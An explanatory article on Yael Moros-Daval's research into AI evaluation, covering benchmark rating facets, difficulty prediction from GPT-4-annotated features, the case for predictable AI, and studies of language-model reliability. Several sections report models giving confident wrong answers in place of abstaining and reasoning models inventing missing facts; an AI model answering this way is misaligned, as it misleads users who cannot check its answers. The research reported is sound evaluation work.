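# Yael Moros-Daval on the reliability of language models and the case for predictable AI

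## Who Yael Moros-Daval is and how the research began

Yael Moros-Daval is an artificial intelligence researcher at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (VRAIN), part of the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain. Moros-Daval studies AI evaluation, or how to measure what AI systems can do. Most of the published work concerns large language models such as GPT-4, which learn from huge quantities of text to continue a given text. People use these models to answer questions, draft documents and write code. The recurring question in the research is whether anyone can know in advance which requests a model will handle correctly.

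Moros-Daval has done nearly all of this work in teams, often with the same three collaborators. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author on every paper below, is a professor in Valencia, currently on partial leave, and Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Fernando Martínez-Plumed also works at VRAIN. Lexin Zhou was a student in Valencia alongside Moros-Daval, has since moved to Princeton, and is the first author of the group's best-known papers.

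Moros-Daval's first publication was a July 2022 workshop paper by Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments*, with Moros-Daval as fourth of six authors. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which makes the case for building AI whose results people can anticipate, appeared as a preprint in 2023, according to the bibliography entry *Yael Moros-Daval*. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2026. In September 2024, *Nature* published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), with Moros-Daval again fourth of six authors. The only one of these papers with Moros-Daval as first author appeared a month later at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in Santiago de Compostela.

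Moros-Daval co-authored two more papers that appeared in 2026. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, a February preprint by Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), is about expressing AI abilities relative to the world's population. Moros-Daval was tenth of 14 authors, and the April version still gives VRAIN as Moros-Daval's affiliation. In April, *Nature* published Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, which introduced the ADeLe scales for rating what a task demands. Moros-Daval was fifth of 26 authors on that paper.

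### Averages and single questions

Evaluators usually test a language model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each question or task is called an instance, and the headline result is the average over all instances. In their 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that averaged 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. That average doesn't give an informed estimate of whether the model will solve a particular problem in the set, and it is even less useful for problems from elsewhere.

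Two models can both score 80% on a benchmark but differ in how predictable their failures are. If one fails exactly the hardest fifth of the questions, a user who can recognise a hard question knows when to check the answer. If the other fails a random fifth, the user has to check everything. An average score also depends on the benchmark as much as on the model, so easier questions raise it even when the model hasn't changed.

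Developers improve language models in two broad ways, scaling up and shaping up. Scaling up means using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more training data and more computation. Shaping up means changing a trained model to follow requests better, through further training on instructions, human feedback on its answers, or filters on its output. Both tend to raise average performance, but they don't necessarily make errors easier to predict. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that models that had been both scaled up and shaped up still failed on easy questions.

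A more direct way to predict errors is to train a second program, called an assessor, to estimate the chance that a model will succeed on a given instance. Researchers can test an assessor in distribution, on new instances from the benchmarks it trained on, or out of distribution, on tasks or benchmarks absent from its training data. Out-of-distribution prediction is much harder. For example, an assessor might learn that long questions are harder in one benchmark, then be tested on another where length is unrelated to difficulty.

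Two measures are often used to evaluate such predictions. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the assessor ranks instances. It is the probability that the assessor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen instance that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures how well the estimates match the observed frequencies. If an assessor is well calibrated, the model succeeds on about 70% of the instances to which the assessor gives a 70% chance. Good performance on one measure doesn't imply good performance on the other. If a model is right 80% of the time, an assessor that outputs 0.8 for every instance has perfect calibration overall but an AUROC of 0.5. An assessor that outputs 0.52 for every success and 0.51 for every failure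 has an AUROC of 1 but is poorly calibrated.

### Rating the tests themselves

The 2022 workshop paper was about benchmarks rather than any model. It began after the OECD approached the researchers. Cohn and colleagues explained in their workshop slides that the OECD's project on AI and the future of skills sought a detailed picture of how humans and AI complement each other. That required knowing what the thousands of existing tests measured.

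Cohn and colleagues drew up 18 facets, which are questions anyone can ask about a benchmark, competition or dataset. Each has a short list of permitted answers. They grouped the facets under validity, consistency and fairness, following American standards for psychological and educational testing. One facet is whether a test measures performance on a task or some underlying capability. Others are whether other skills contaminate the results and whether the test includes features, such as difficulty, for breaking the results down.

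Two of the authors coordinated the work. The other four, including Moros-Daval and Zhou, were students whom the coordinators had picked through interviews, and they did the rating. All four rated the first 13 instruments, and pairs of them rated the other ten. Their agreement varied a good deal by facet. The raters were unanimous about a test's purpose (research or certification) for 22 of the 23 instruments, but about task versus capability for only nine. The authors attributed some of the disagreement to the tests, whose designers often did not make clear what they meant to measure.

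Raters judged only around half of the 23 instruments specific, and most of those meant to measure a capability were contaminated by other skills. Nearly all of the 23 were fixed datasets, and almost none chose questions adaptively. Contamination was common in tests built on natural language, and the authors thought this might be because it is hard to isolate one capability when every question also requires reading. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo later applied the facets to 36 instruments in a chapter for the OECD. Both samples were small and hand-picked from thousands of tests, so the percentages are weak evidence about the whole field, but the problem with language tests was defined well enough to work on.

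### Predicting difficulty from the wording of a question

A language model may fail a question about law because the law is too hard or because the wording is. In their 2024 ECAI paper, *Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo tried to separate the two by checking how much of a question's difficulty they could predict from features of its language.

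They defined 11 such features, which they call meta-features:

- **Uncertainty**, on a scale from 0 to 10, and **vocabulary**, from 0 to 1, based on how rare the words are.
- **Negation**, **modality** (claims of necessity or possibility), and expressions of **time** and **space**.
- **Anaphora**, the use of a pronoun or similar word to refer back to something, and **compositionality**, the number of levels at which the meaning of the whole builds on the meaning of its parts.
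- **Theory of mind**, the need to attribute mental states to people, and **reasoning**.
- **Noise**, the number of typing errors per character.

Some of these have a counting rule. Others use worked examples to anchor the scale, and the authors concede that such levels are conventions, not absolute measures.

The researchers used GPT-4 to annotate each question, which they split into sentences and answer options. In a separate prompt for each piece, they told the model to act as an expert in linguistics, defined one feature, gave its scale and some examples, and asked for the level. They replaced any value outside the scale with the nearest limit, then averaged over the sentences to get a value for the whole instance. This produced more than 933,000 annotations for about 25,000 instances. Averaging can hide difficulty, because one complex sentence among nine simple ones has little effect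 on the result.

They defined the difficulty of an instance by how many models fail it:

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{correct}_i$$

Here *N* is the number of models, and *correct* is 1 for a model that answered correctly and 0 otherwise. If 24 of 32 models get a question right, its difficulty is 0.25. Item response theory, the standard approach in psychological testing, infers difficulty from test-takers' answers. Moros-Daval and colleagues used the models' answers only to define the difficulty score, which they then tried to predict from the question's text. But the score depends on which models are in the pool. Adding better models lowers the difficulty of the questions, even though their wording hasn't changed. The score also describes the pool as a whole, while a user would want to know about a single model.

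The data came from two public collections, BIG-bench and HELM, which record many models' answers to each question. The models ranged from 2 million to 540 billion parameters. The researchers trained a separate random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, for each of 13 tasks. They trained each forest on three quarters of its task's instances and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same kind of predictor on older measures of how hard a text is for people. These included the Flesch score (based on sentence length and syllables), a Scrabble score for words, and the type-token ratio (the share of distinct words in a text).

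They scored both by R², which compares a predictor's squared errors with those of always guessing the average difficulty. A perfect predictor gets 1, guessing the average gets 0, and anything worse gets a negative score. The table gives their reported results, ordered by how much the new features improved R².

| Task | What it asks for | R², meta-features | R², readability measures |
|---|---|---|---|
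| Epistemic Reasoning | Whether one sentence entails another | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| Formal Fallacies | Telling valid arguments from fallacies | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Legal Support | Legal reasoning | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| BBQ | Answers free of social bias | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Abstract Narrative Understanding | Matching a story to a proverb | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| MMLU College Chemistry | Subject knowledge | 0.77 | 0.74 |
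| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness and common sense | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| LSAT | Analytical reasoning from law school admission tests | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| MMLU Computer Security | Subject knowledge | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| MMLU Econometrics | Subject knowledge | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| MMLU US Foreign Policy | Subject knowledge | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| OpenbookQA | Common sense with some science | −0.04 | 0.01 |

The abstract presents the method as more accurate than readability scores and cites MMLU, a large test of subject knowledge, as its example of strong prediction. The method does predict well on MMLU, but the older readability formulas did slightly better on three of the four MMLU subjects, at a tiny fraction of the cost of querying GPT-4. The method's advantage comes from other tasks, and the first three rows of the table account for about nine tenths of the total gain in R² over the 13 tasks.

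Epistemic Reasoning, the most striking of them, shows why the new features can help. In one item, Charles remembers that Amelia believes something, and the model must decide whether it follows that Amelia believes it. It does, because people can only remember what is true. If Charles only suspected it, the conclusion would not follow. Changing "remembers" to "suspects" barely affects a formula that counts syllables, but it plausibly affects a score for uncertainty.

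The meaning of the good MMLU results is more open to dispute. Moros-Daval and colleagues conclude that tasks whose difficulty both methods predict well have a linguistic basis, and they describe the MMLU items as mostly tests of language understanding. Vocabulary was the most important of the 11 features overall, with an average rank of 1.46, followed by uncertainty at 2.38. But rare words go with obscure subjects. One computer security question asks what exploiting the "Heartbleed" bug permits, which combines an unusual word with the need to know about the bug. The vocabulary score could therefore reflect how much knowledge a question requires. If so, it would still predict difficulty, but the linguistic explanation would be wrong. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

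On five tasks neither method did well. The researchers had results from only six models for HellaSwag and OpenbookQA, so difficulty could take just seven values, and they suggest that this may have hurt the predictions. That can't explain the poor predictions for LSAT, which had results from at least 32 models. They also suggest that these tasks require more advanced abilities that neither set of features captures. That seems right for LSAT, though it is awkward for this explanation that "reasoning" was one of the 11 features and was seldom important, even on the tasks where the new method did best.

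The annotations are a weak point. Moros-Daval and colleagues say that automated annotation is typically about as accurate as human annotation, but they cite a handbook from 2012, more than a decade before GPT-4. The paper reports no comparison of its own between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings. High R² values show that the ratings carry information about difficulty, but they don't show that each rating measures the feature it is named for, such as modality.

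Each of the 13 predictors was tested on the same task it was trained on, so all of these results are in distribution. They don't show whether a forest trained on foreign policy questions would be useful on chemistry. The authors proposed adding features for specialised knowledge where language was not enough. The ADeLe scales of 2026 include knowledge and use a single set of rubrics for all tasks.

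## The argument that AI should be predictable

In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) make the general case for the kind of prediction that Moros-Daval attempted in the ECAI paper. They submitted the article to the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in October 2023, and the final version appeared online on 30 January 2026. The contribution statement credits Moros-Daval, one of 15 authors, with drafting and editing the text, and seven of the others with the concept as well.

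According to the abstract, predictability should take priority over performance. The authors use "validity" as a general term for a good outcome, covering any measurable indicator, such as correctness, safety or response time. Predictability is how well a given class of predictors can anticipate validity, which doesn't require knowing what the system will do. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know whether it will arrive safely, not when it will brake, and someone who asks a language model for an original speech would be disappointed to know the words in advance.

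The paper's main example is six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. Each has an expected validity of 62.5%, averaged over all journeys, but they fail under different conditions. Car A's results depend on how winding the road is, car B's on how foggy it is, and C's and D's on both. No simple function of these two features can capture the pattern in E's and F's results, if there is one.

How useful each car is depends on the pattern of its failures, as it does for two models that both score 80% on a benchmark. If car A fails on the most winding 37.5% of journeys and no others, its owner can take the train for those. A car that fails at random has a 37.5% chance of failure on every trip.

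### Five things that depend on prediction

Zhou and colleagues argue that trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all depend on predictability. The argument is most direct for safety. Operators should run a system only where the risk is low, and to refuse risky journeys they need to estimate the probability of harm on each one. Control is similar, because a human driver who can take over in difficult conditions is useful only if the driver can recognise those conditions early enough. Otherwise the driver provides a false sense of security and may even make things worse.

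Most passengers will never understand how the car works, and the authors think they don't have to in order to trust it. To rely on it neither too much nor too little, they need to be able to judge from the weather and the road whether it will cope. Liability applies when a different decision could have avoided a foreseeable risk. The authors would ask whether any available, diligent method could have predicted the harm, not whether the designers did predict it. That standard would become stricter over time, because better predictors make more accidents foreseeable.

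The example for alignment is a passenger who asks for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner, although that route follows a winding road that has made them sick before. A gentler detour might be better. Whether the journey is good therefore depends on the passenger, and a predictor needs information about the user as well as the road. This is the weakest of the five arguments, because predicting that a system will act against a user's interests helps the user avoid the system but doesn't give it better aims.

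The agenda overlaps with some older fields. Explainable AI tries to account for a decision after the system has made it, while a validity predictor can work before the system runs and needn't give reasons. Uncertainty estimation usually relies on the system's own probabilities. Formal verification aims to prove that a system meets its specification, but nobody has a full specification for a general-purpose model. Zhou and colleagues settle for estimating how likely the system is to work in a given case.

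### Measuring unpredictability

They define unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor in a limited class can reach:

$$\text{unpredictability} = \min_{f \in F_b} \text{E}\left[ S(f(i, s, u), v) \right]$$

Here *i* is the instance, *s* the system and *u* the user. A predictor *f* forecasts validity from these, *v* is the actual validity, and *S* scores the error of the forecast. E is the average over the mix of instances, systems and users that occurs in practice. $F_b$ is a class of predictors with a budget *b*, such as a limit on computation or on the number of inputs. If the class is logistic functions (S-shaped curves between 0 and 1) of *b* features, cars A and B have low unpredictability with one feature, cars C and D need two, and cars E and F remain unpredictable even with two.

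Unpredictability is therefore not a property of the system alone. Someone who finds a more informative feature can lower it without touching the car.

One choice for *S* is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Forecasters average it over many cases, and lower is better. Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best forecast for heads is 0.7, which scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the coin lands heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it lands tails. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and nobody can do better. In general, if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

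$$(f - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *f* equals *p*. The second is randomness that no forecaster can remove. Forecasting heads with certainty would raise the coin's score to 0.30, and forecasting 0.5 would raise it to 0.25.

The best possible Brier score is about 0.23 for a car that fails on a random 37.5% of journeys, and 0 for car A if winding roads fully determine its failures. But the best possible score also falls as a system's success rate approaches 0% or 100%. For a car that fails at random on one journey in twenty, it is 0.0475, although nobody can predict which journeys will fail. Comparing the Brier scores of systems with different success rates is therefore misleading.

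Zhou and colleagues give a real example from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which software agents look for rewards in a virtual arena. Forecasting the overall success rate for every attempt gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's average success rate instead lowered the score to 0.176, and a model that also used the reward's size, distance and position lowered it to 0.154, so most of the improvement came from knowing which agent was making the attempt.

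These predictions can be used to find a system's validity envelope, the largest set of conditions in which expected validity is at least ω and prediction error is at most σ. A delivery firm might require 95% success and a Brier score no higher than 0.05, run its robots only on routes that meet both requirements, and use human couriers elsewhere. A robot that is unreliable overall can still be worth having if its envelope covers enough routes.

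### Who should make the prediction

People, the system itself or an external model could make the forecast. People already do so when they decide a question isn't worth asking a chatbot, but they aren't good at it. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, whose participants judged AI as they would judge a person. One wrong answer to a question that seemed easy made them distrust the system, and one right answer to a hard question made them trust it too much. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, which anyone can get by answering 50% every time. A calibrated predictor did better, scoring 0.15. Human ratings of difficulty do help predict models' errors, as the 2024 *Nature* paper found, but people use that information poorly.

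The system's own confidence can be a strong predictor of its success if it is well calibrated. But fine-tuning and training on human preferences can damage that calibration, and the operator usually has to pay to run the system before learning that the answer is doubtful. Training a system to predict its own success may also conflict with training it to succeed. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' risk scores were poorly calibrated but often useful for deciding when to abstain. The scores worked best on tasks where the model performed well, so they give users the least warning on tasks where failures are most common.

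The authors favour external predictors, including assessors. An assessor learns from records that each contain a system description, an instance and a score. It can make predictions without running the system, and its owner can train separate versions to predict correctness, safety or anything else with a score. But it needs results for individual instances, which are harder to find than averages.

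### The GPT-3 case

Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built an early assessor for language models doing data wrangling, which means turning messy entries, such as dates in many formats, into a standard form. They used results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models on 119 small tasks, and trained a single random forest to cover all the models. Its inputs included the language model's size, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and simple features such as whether an entry contained digits. They kept all models' results on the same instance together, in either the training set or the test set.

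The assessor had an AUROC of 0.916 and a Brier score of 0.135 on the GPT-3 results. GPT-3's own confidence did slightly better, at 0.929 and 0.110, but getting it required running GPT-3. When the researchers rejected every instance with a predicted chance of success below 1%, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

The success rate without rejection was 55.2%, so 1,000 requests would produce 552 correct answers and 448 failures. The rule would reject about 206 of the failures and 8 of the correct answers, and 69% of the remaining answers would be correct. That is a good reduction in failures for a program that needs little compute, but it is much less impressive as a safety measure, because almost a third of the accepted answers would still be wrong. The assessor also underestimated the models' success on the instances it rejected, giving each a chance below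 1% when the models got nearly 4% of them right.

### Useless but predictable systems

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable. A forecast of 0 is right every time, so the system's unpredictability is 0, the same as for a system that always succeeds. Zhou and colleagues accept this and say developers should look for a good trade-off between validity and predictability. The validity envelope already accounts for this trade-off, because a system that always fails has an empty envelope for any ω above zero.

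Making systems simpler doesn't solve the problem either. A program that sends every customer complaint to the same department behaves completely predictably, but predicting which complaints it gets right requires working out where each one belongs, which is the task the program was meant to do.

The trade-off answers the objection, but it also weakens the thesis. In the Animal-AI contest, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable. The paper suggests that Juohmaru could be preferable when accuracy is plotted against predictability. But neither entry is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone can step in when one is predicted. The body of the paper makes a more modest claim than the abstract, that more predictable systems are preferable "all else being equal". The car example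 supports that claim, but it doesn't support putting predictability ahead of performance in general, because the cars perform identically.

### New tests and new systems

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of this trade-off for pairs of a model and an assessor. Moros-Daval was not involved, but five of the seven authors also co-wrote the Predictable AI paper. The benchmark ranks the pairs with an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the model's accuracy on the remaining instances as the assessor rejects more of them. A user with a fixed tolerance for error can use the curve to find the "predictably valid region", the share of instances the user can accept while staying within that tolerance, which is zero for a model that always fails.

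They paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors and tested the 492 pairs on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Most assessors did about as well as chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The best model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a tolerance of 20% errors was fairly easy to meet. The regions shrank drastically at tolerances of 10% and 5%, and fell to nearly nothing for every pair at stricter ones. The regions were also smaller when the researchers used assessors trained on MMLU-Pro for a different collection of questions, BIG-Bench Hard. The best pairs there were not the best on MMLU-Pro, so good results on familiar questions didn't show which assessors would work well on new ones.

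These assessors were given only a numerical representation of each question's text. Unpredictability depends on the best predictor in a class, so their failure doesn't show that the models are inherently unpredictable, though a hospital or a bank can use only the predictors that exist. Assessors built on demand levels have since scored higher on other questions.

Much recent work is about agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), by Ge and colleagues, reported useful predictions for coding tasks and for combinations of model and supporting software that were not in the training data. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, objected to its use of AUROC. In their own data, which combined strong and weak agents, a predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUROC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed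 more often. They instead measured how well predictions ranked the tasks within each of 17 benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Their best predictor reached 0.399 when trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on benchmarks absent from its training data.

The GPT-3 result also needs caution, because part of the assessor's high AUROC may come from the number of worked examples in each prompt rather than from recognising hard entries. The assessor's input included that number, and the largest GPT-3 model went from 56% correct with one example to almost 90% with ten.

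An agent may also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compared repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. Early in an attempt, monitors predicted failure little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping attempts early would be worthwhile only at an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, and deciding in advance how much computation to give each task worked better. This supports making predictions before the system runs, as Zhou and colleagues propose, but it also suggests that for some failures we can currently estimate only how likely they are, not which attempts will fail.

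An assessor for one model may not work for its successor. In *100 instances is all you need* (2024), Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo trained one assessor for many models and gave it each new model's results on a small set of reference questions. This worked about as well as a dedicated assessor on familiar kinds of question, but less well on unfamiliar ones. Average scores are easier to predict. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimated models' missing benchmark scores from their known ones, with a typical error of 7.6% for the median model. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a method for predicting overall capability. The method carried over well to stronger models with public weights but only to varying degrees to closed ones, and its errors varied substantially between historical periods.

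Nearly all of this evidence is about correctness, while the argument from safety needs forecasts of harmful behaviour. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) comes closer to this by testing whether Claude Opus 5.5 could predict how training a model towards one behavioural tendency would change its other tendencies. The best forecasts had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the measured changes. Results from other models given the same training predicted the changes better.

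## Why larger and more instructable models were found less reliable

In the 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues asked whether errors had become easier to anticipate as language models improved. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open family built by the BigScience project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. The rest were "shaped-up" models, such as GPT-4 and the chat versions of LLaMA-2. All of them are now several generations old, so only later studies can show whether the findings still hold.

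### Five benchmarks and two surveys

The researchers used five benchmarks, each with its own measure of how hard a question is for people.

| Benchmark | Task | Instances | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adding two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagram | Unscrambling a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Naming the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
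| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human ratings |
| Transforms | Reformatting or editing information, such as a timetable | 730 | Length of the text and amount of editing |

The researchers put every question to every model in 15 wordings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and websites. This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to mark by hand, so they wrote text-matching rules to classify them as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, hedging and text that didn't amount to an answer.

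They also ran two surveys on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. In the first, S1, people judged how hard questions were and tried to answer them. The researchers used these judgements to convert each measure of difficulty to a common scale from 0 to 100, which shows the percentage of people expected to fail. The sum 24427 + 7120 has a difficulty of about 35, and an anagram of "quoting" about 50. In the second survey, S2, people saw a model's output and marked it as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure.

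### Failures on easy questions

Human expectations were a good guide to the models' accuracy, which fell as questions got harder for people. The correlations were high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. But the models never became dependable on the easy questions, except in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

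Zhou and colleagues call the match between human difficulty and model errors difficulty concordance. It is highest for a model that answers everything correctly up to some level of difficulty and fails everything above it. This is a stricter requirement than correlation. If a model's accuracy fell steadily from 60% on the easiest questions to 40% on the hardest, the correlation with difficulty would be perfect, but there would be no level below which a user could stop checking the answers. Shaped-up models had lower concordance than raw ones, although they were correct more often. In AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Moros-Daval said there was "no 'safe zone' in which models can be trusted to work perfectly".

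"Easy" is relative in some of the benchmarks, though. One of the paper's sample locality questions asks for the most populous city less than 27 km from Toronto, and its difficulty is about 92. The paper acknowledges that difficulty values were high for some benchmarks because most participants were not experts. The finding is more striking for short anagrams, which nearly anyone can solve.

### Wrong answers in place of avoidance

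Early GPT models often produced text that wasn't an answer. In later models, wrong answers replaced much of this text, and avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA family changed in the same direction, but less. The remaining avoidance was at best weakly related to difficulty, whereas a cautious model would decline more often as questions got harder.

People could in principle make up for this by catching the errors, but in S2 they often marked wrong answers as correct, even though they could choose "unsure" and could recognise which questions were hard. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams came close to being safe, because their answers are simple to check.

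Later research also suggests that people accept language models' answers too readily. A team led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, and that adding expressions of uncertainty to the answers helps (UC Irvine, 2025). In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. Bilingual participants relied on such wording less in German than in English, and more in Japanese, so the risk of using the same phrase varies by language.

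Reliability also depends on how a question is worded. The paper's introduction gives the example of a model that fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds on "3913 + 92 =". To measure this, the researchers estimated the chance that a response would stay in the same category when the wording changed. Shaped-up models were more stable overall, but at every level of difficulty, responses to some questions still depended on the wording. Some wordings worked unusually well on hard questions and worse on easy ones, so a user who chose a prompt by testing it on hard questions could get more errors on easy ones.

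### Separating scaling from shaping

GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in size, data and training method, so comparing them can't show which change mattered. Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA-2 models allow a cleaner comparison because each exists in a raw and a shaped-up version with the same pre-training. Any difference within a pair therefore comes from shaping, while comparing raw models of different sizes shows the effect of scaling.

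Shaping greatly reduced avoidance and increased wrong answers. Scaling made models correct more often, but it did not reduce the share of wrong answers, and among raw models that share rose considerably. Comparing raw models with their shaped-up versions can't establish which part of shaping was responsible. BLOOM's shaped-up versions had extra training on many tasks with instructions, while LLaMA-2's chat versions also learned from human feedback and had safety training.

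### What "less reliable" means

The paper's measure of overconfident answering is ultracrepidarianism, the proportion of non-correct responses that are wrong answers:

$$\text{ultracrepidarianism} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{avoidant} + \text{incorrect}}$$

Take two invented models that each respond to 100 questions.

| | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Ultracrepidarianism | Share of answers given that are wrong |
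|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 50 | 20 | 29% | 40% |
| Newer model | 70 | 5 | 25 | 83% | 26% |

The newer model is much more accurate, but its ultracrepidarianism has nearly tripled. When it can't answer a question correctly, it almost always answers anyway. It also gives five more wrong answers in total. Even so, its answers are more likely to be right than the older model's, because it correctly answers 70 of the 95 questions it attempts.

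Ultracrepidarianism can also rise without any increase in errors. If the newer model had given 75 correct, 5 avoidant and 20 incorrect responses, the measure would still have gone from 29% to 80%, because correct answers would have replaced most of the avoidant ones.

Suppose a user can't check anything and a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right one does good. The older model is then worth 30 − 20*L* and the newer one 70 − 25*L*. The older one is worth more only when *L* is above 8, where both do more harm than good, so such a user should prefer the newer model whenever either is worth using. The paper's case against the newer models therefore has to rest on where the errors fall and whether people notice them, rather than on the totals. Where they fall matters because users are least likely to check wrong answers to easy questions.

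### Objections and replies

The study leaves out models that reason at length before answering and models that can use tools such as a calculator, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation. Outside experts gave this more weight in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, pointed out that the journal had taken over a year to publish the work. Haya Coll tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia doubted that many people use language models for anagrams, sums or distances between cities, which are particularly difficult for the models. Models also failed at low difficulty on the science and transforms benchmarks, which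 are closer to ordinary use.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues answered the point about newer models with a collection of examples from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models took between 50 and more than 140 seconds to give a wrong answer, when they could have declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a hard science question but failed a much simpler one. The researchers picked these examples, which they call anecdotal, so the collection shows that such failures still happened but not how often. The examples are compatible with Haya Coll's impression that o1-preview was better.

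A more serious objection is that much of the early models' avoidance wasn't caution. A raw GPT-3 model that continues a question with irrelevant text hasn't recognised the limits of its knowledge, and the user gets only an obvious failure. The researchers found that when shaped-up models avoided a question, they more often admitted to not knowing the answer, which the researchers welcomed. But this pattern was inconsistent and too small to offset the overall drop in avoidance. The comparison with GPT-3 is weak evidence that models became less prudent. The fall in avoidance from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4 is better evidence because both models had been trained to follow instructions.

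Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers aimed for higher benchmark scores and models that look diligent, and got both. They don't conclude that scaling and shaping must make models unreliable. Larger training collections may contain more difficult material, and shaping has usually penalised answers that hedge. They propose collecting much more data on how difficult people find questions and which errors they miss, then training models to fail where people expect and to make errors that people can spot. They also suggest letting models in medicine and other critical areas decline to answer, or pairing them with a separate AI supervisor.

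### Do newer models know when not to answer?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions without a definite answer. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. A good response would be to ask for the weight or explain that the dose depends on it. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises and some whose answers may have changed since training.

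Among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on how often they abstained when they should. In a comparison of two reasoning models with the models they were built from, the extra training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented information missing from the question, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason longer raised accuracy but generally made abstention even worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal processing distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, but that the models didn't abstain on the unsolvable ones.

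Not every kind of shaping has the same effect. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one model through its stages of training and found that shaping improved abstention overall, except on questions that left out necessary context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, made abstention worse. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not and was right 88% of the time, so minor differences between models shouldn't carry much weight. Unanswerable questions also differ from the hard ones in the *Nature* study, which a better model could have answered.

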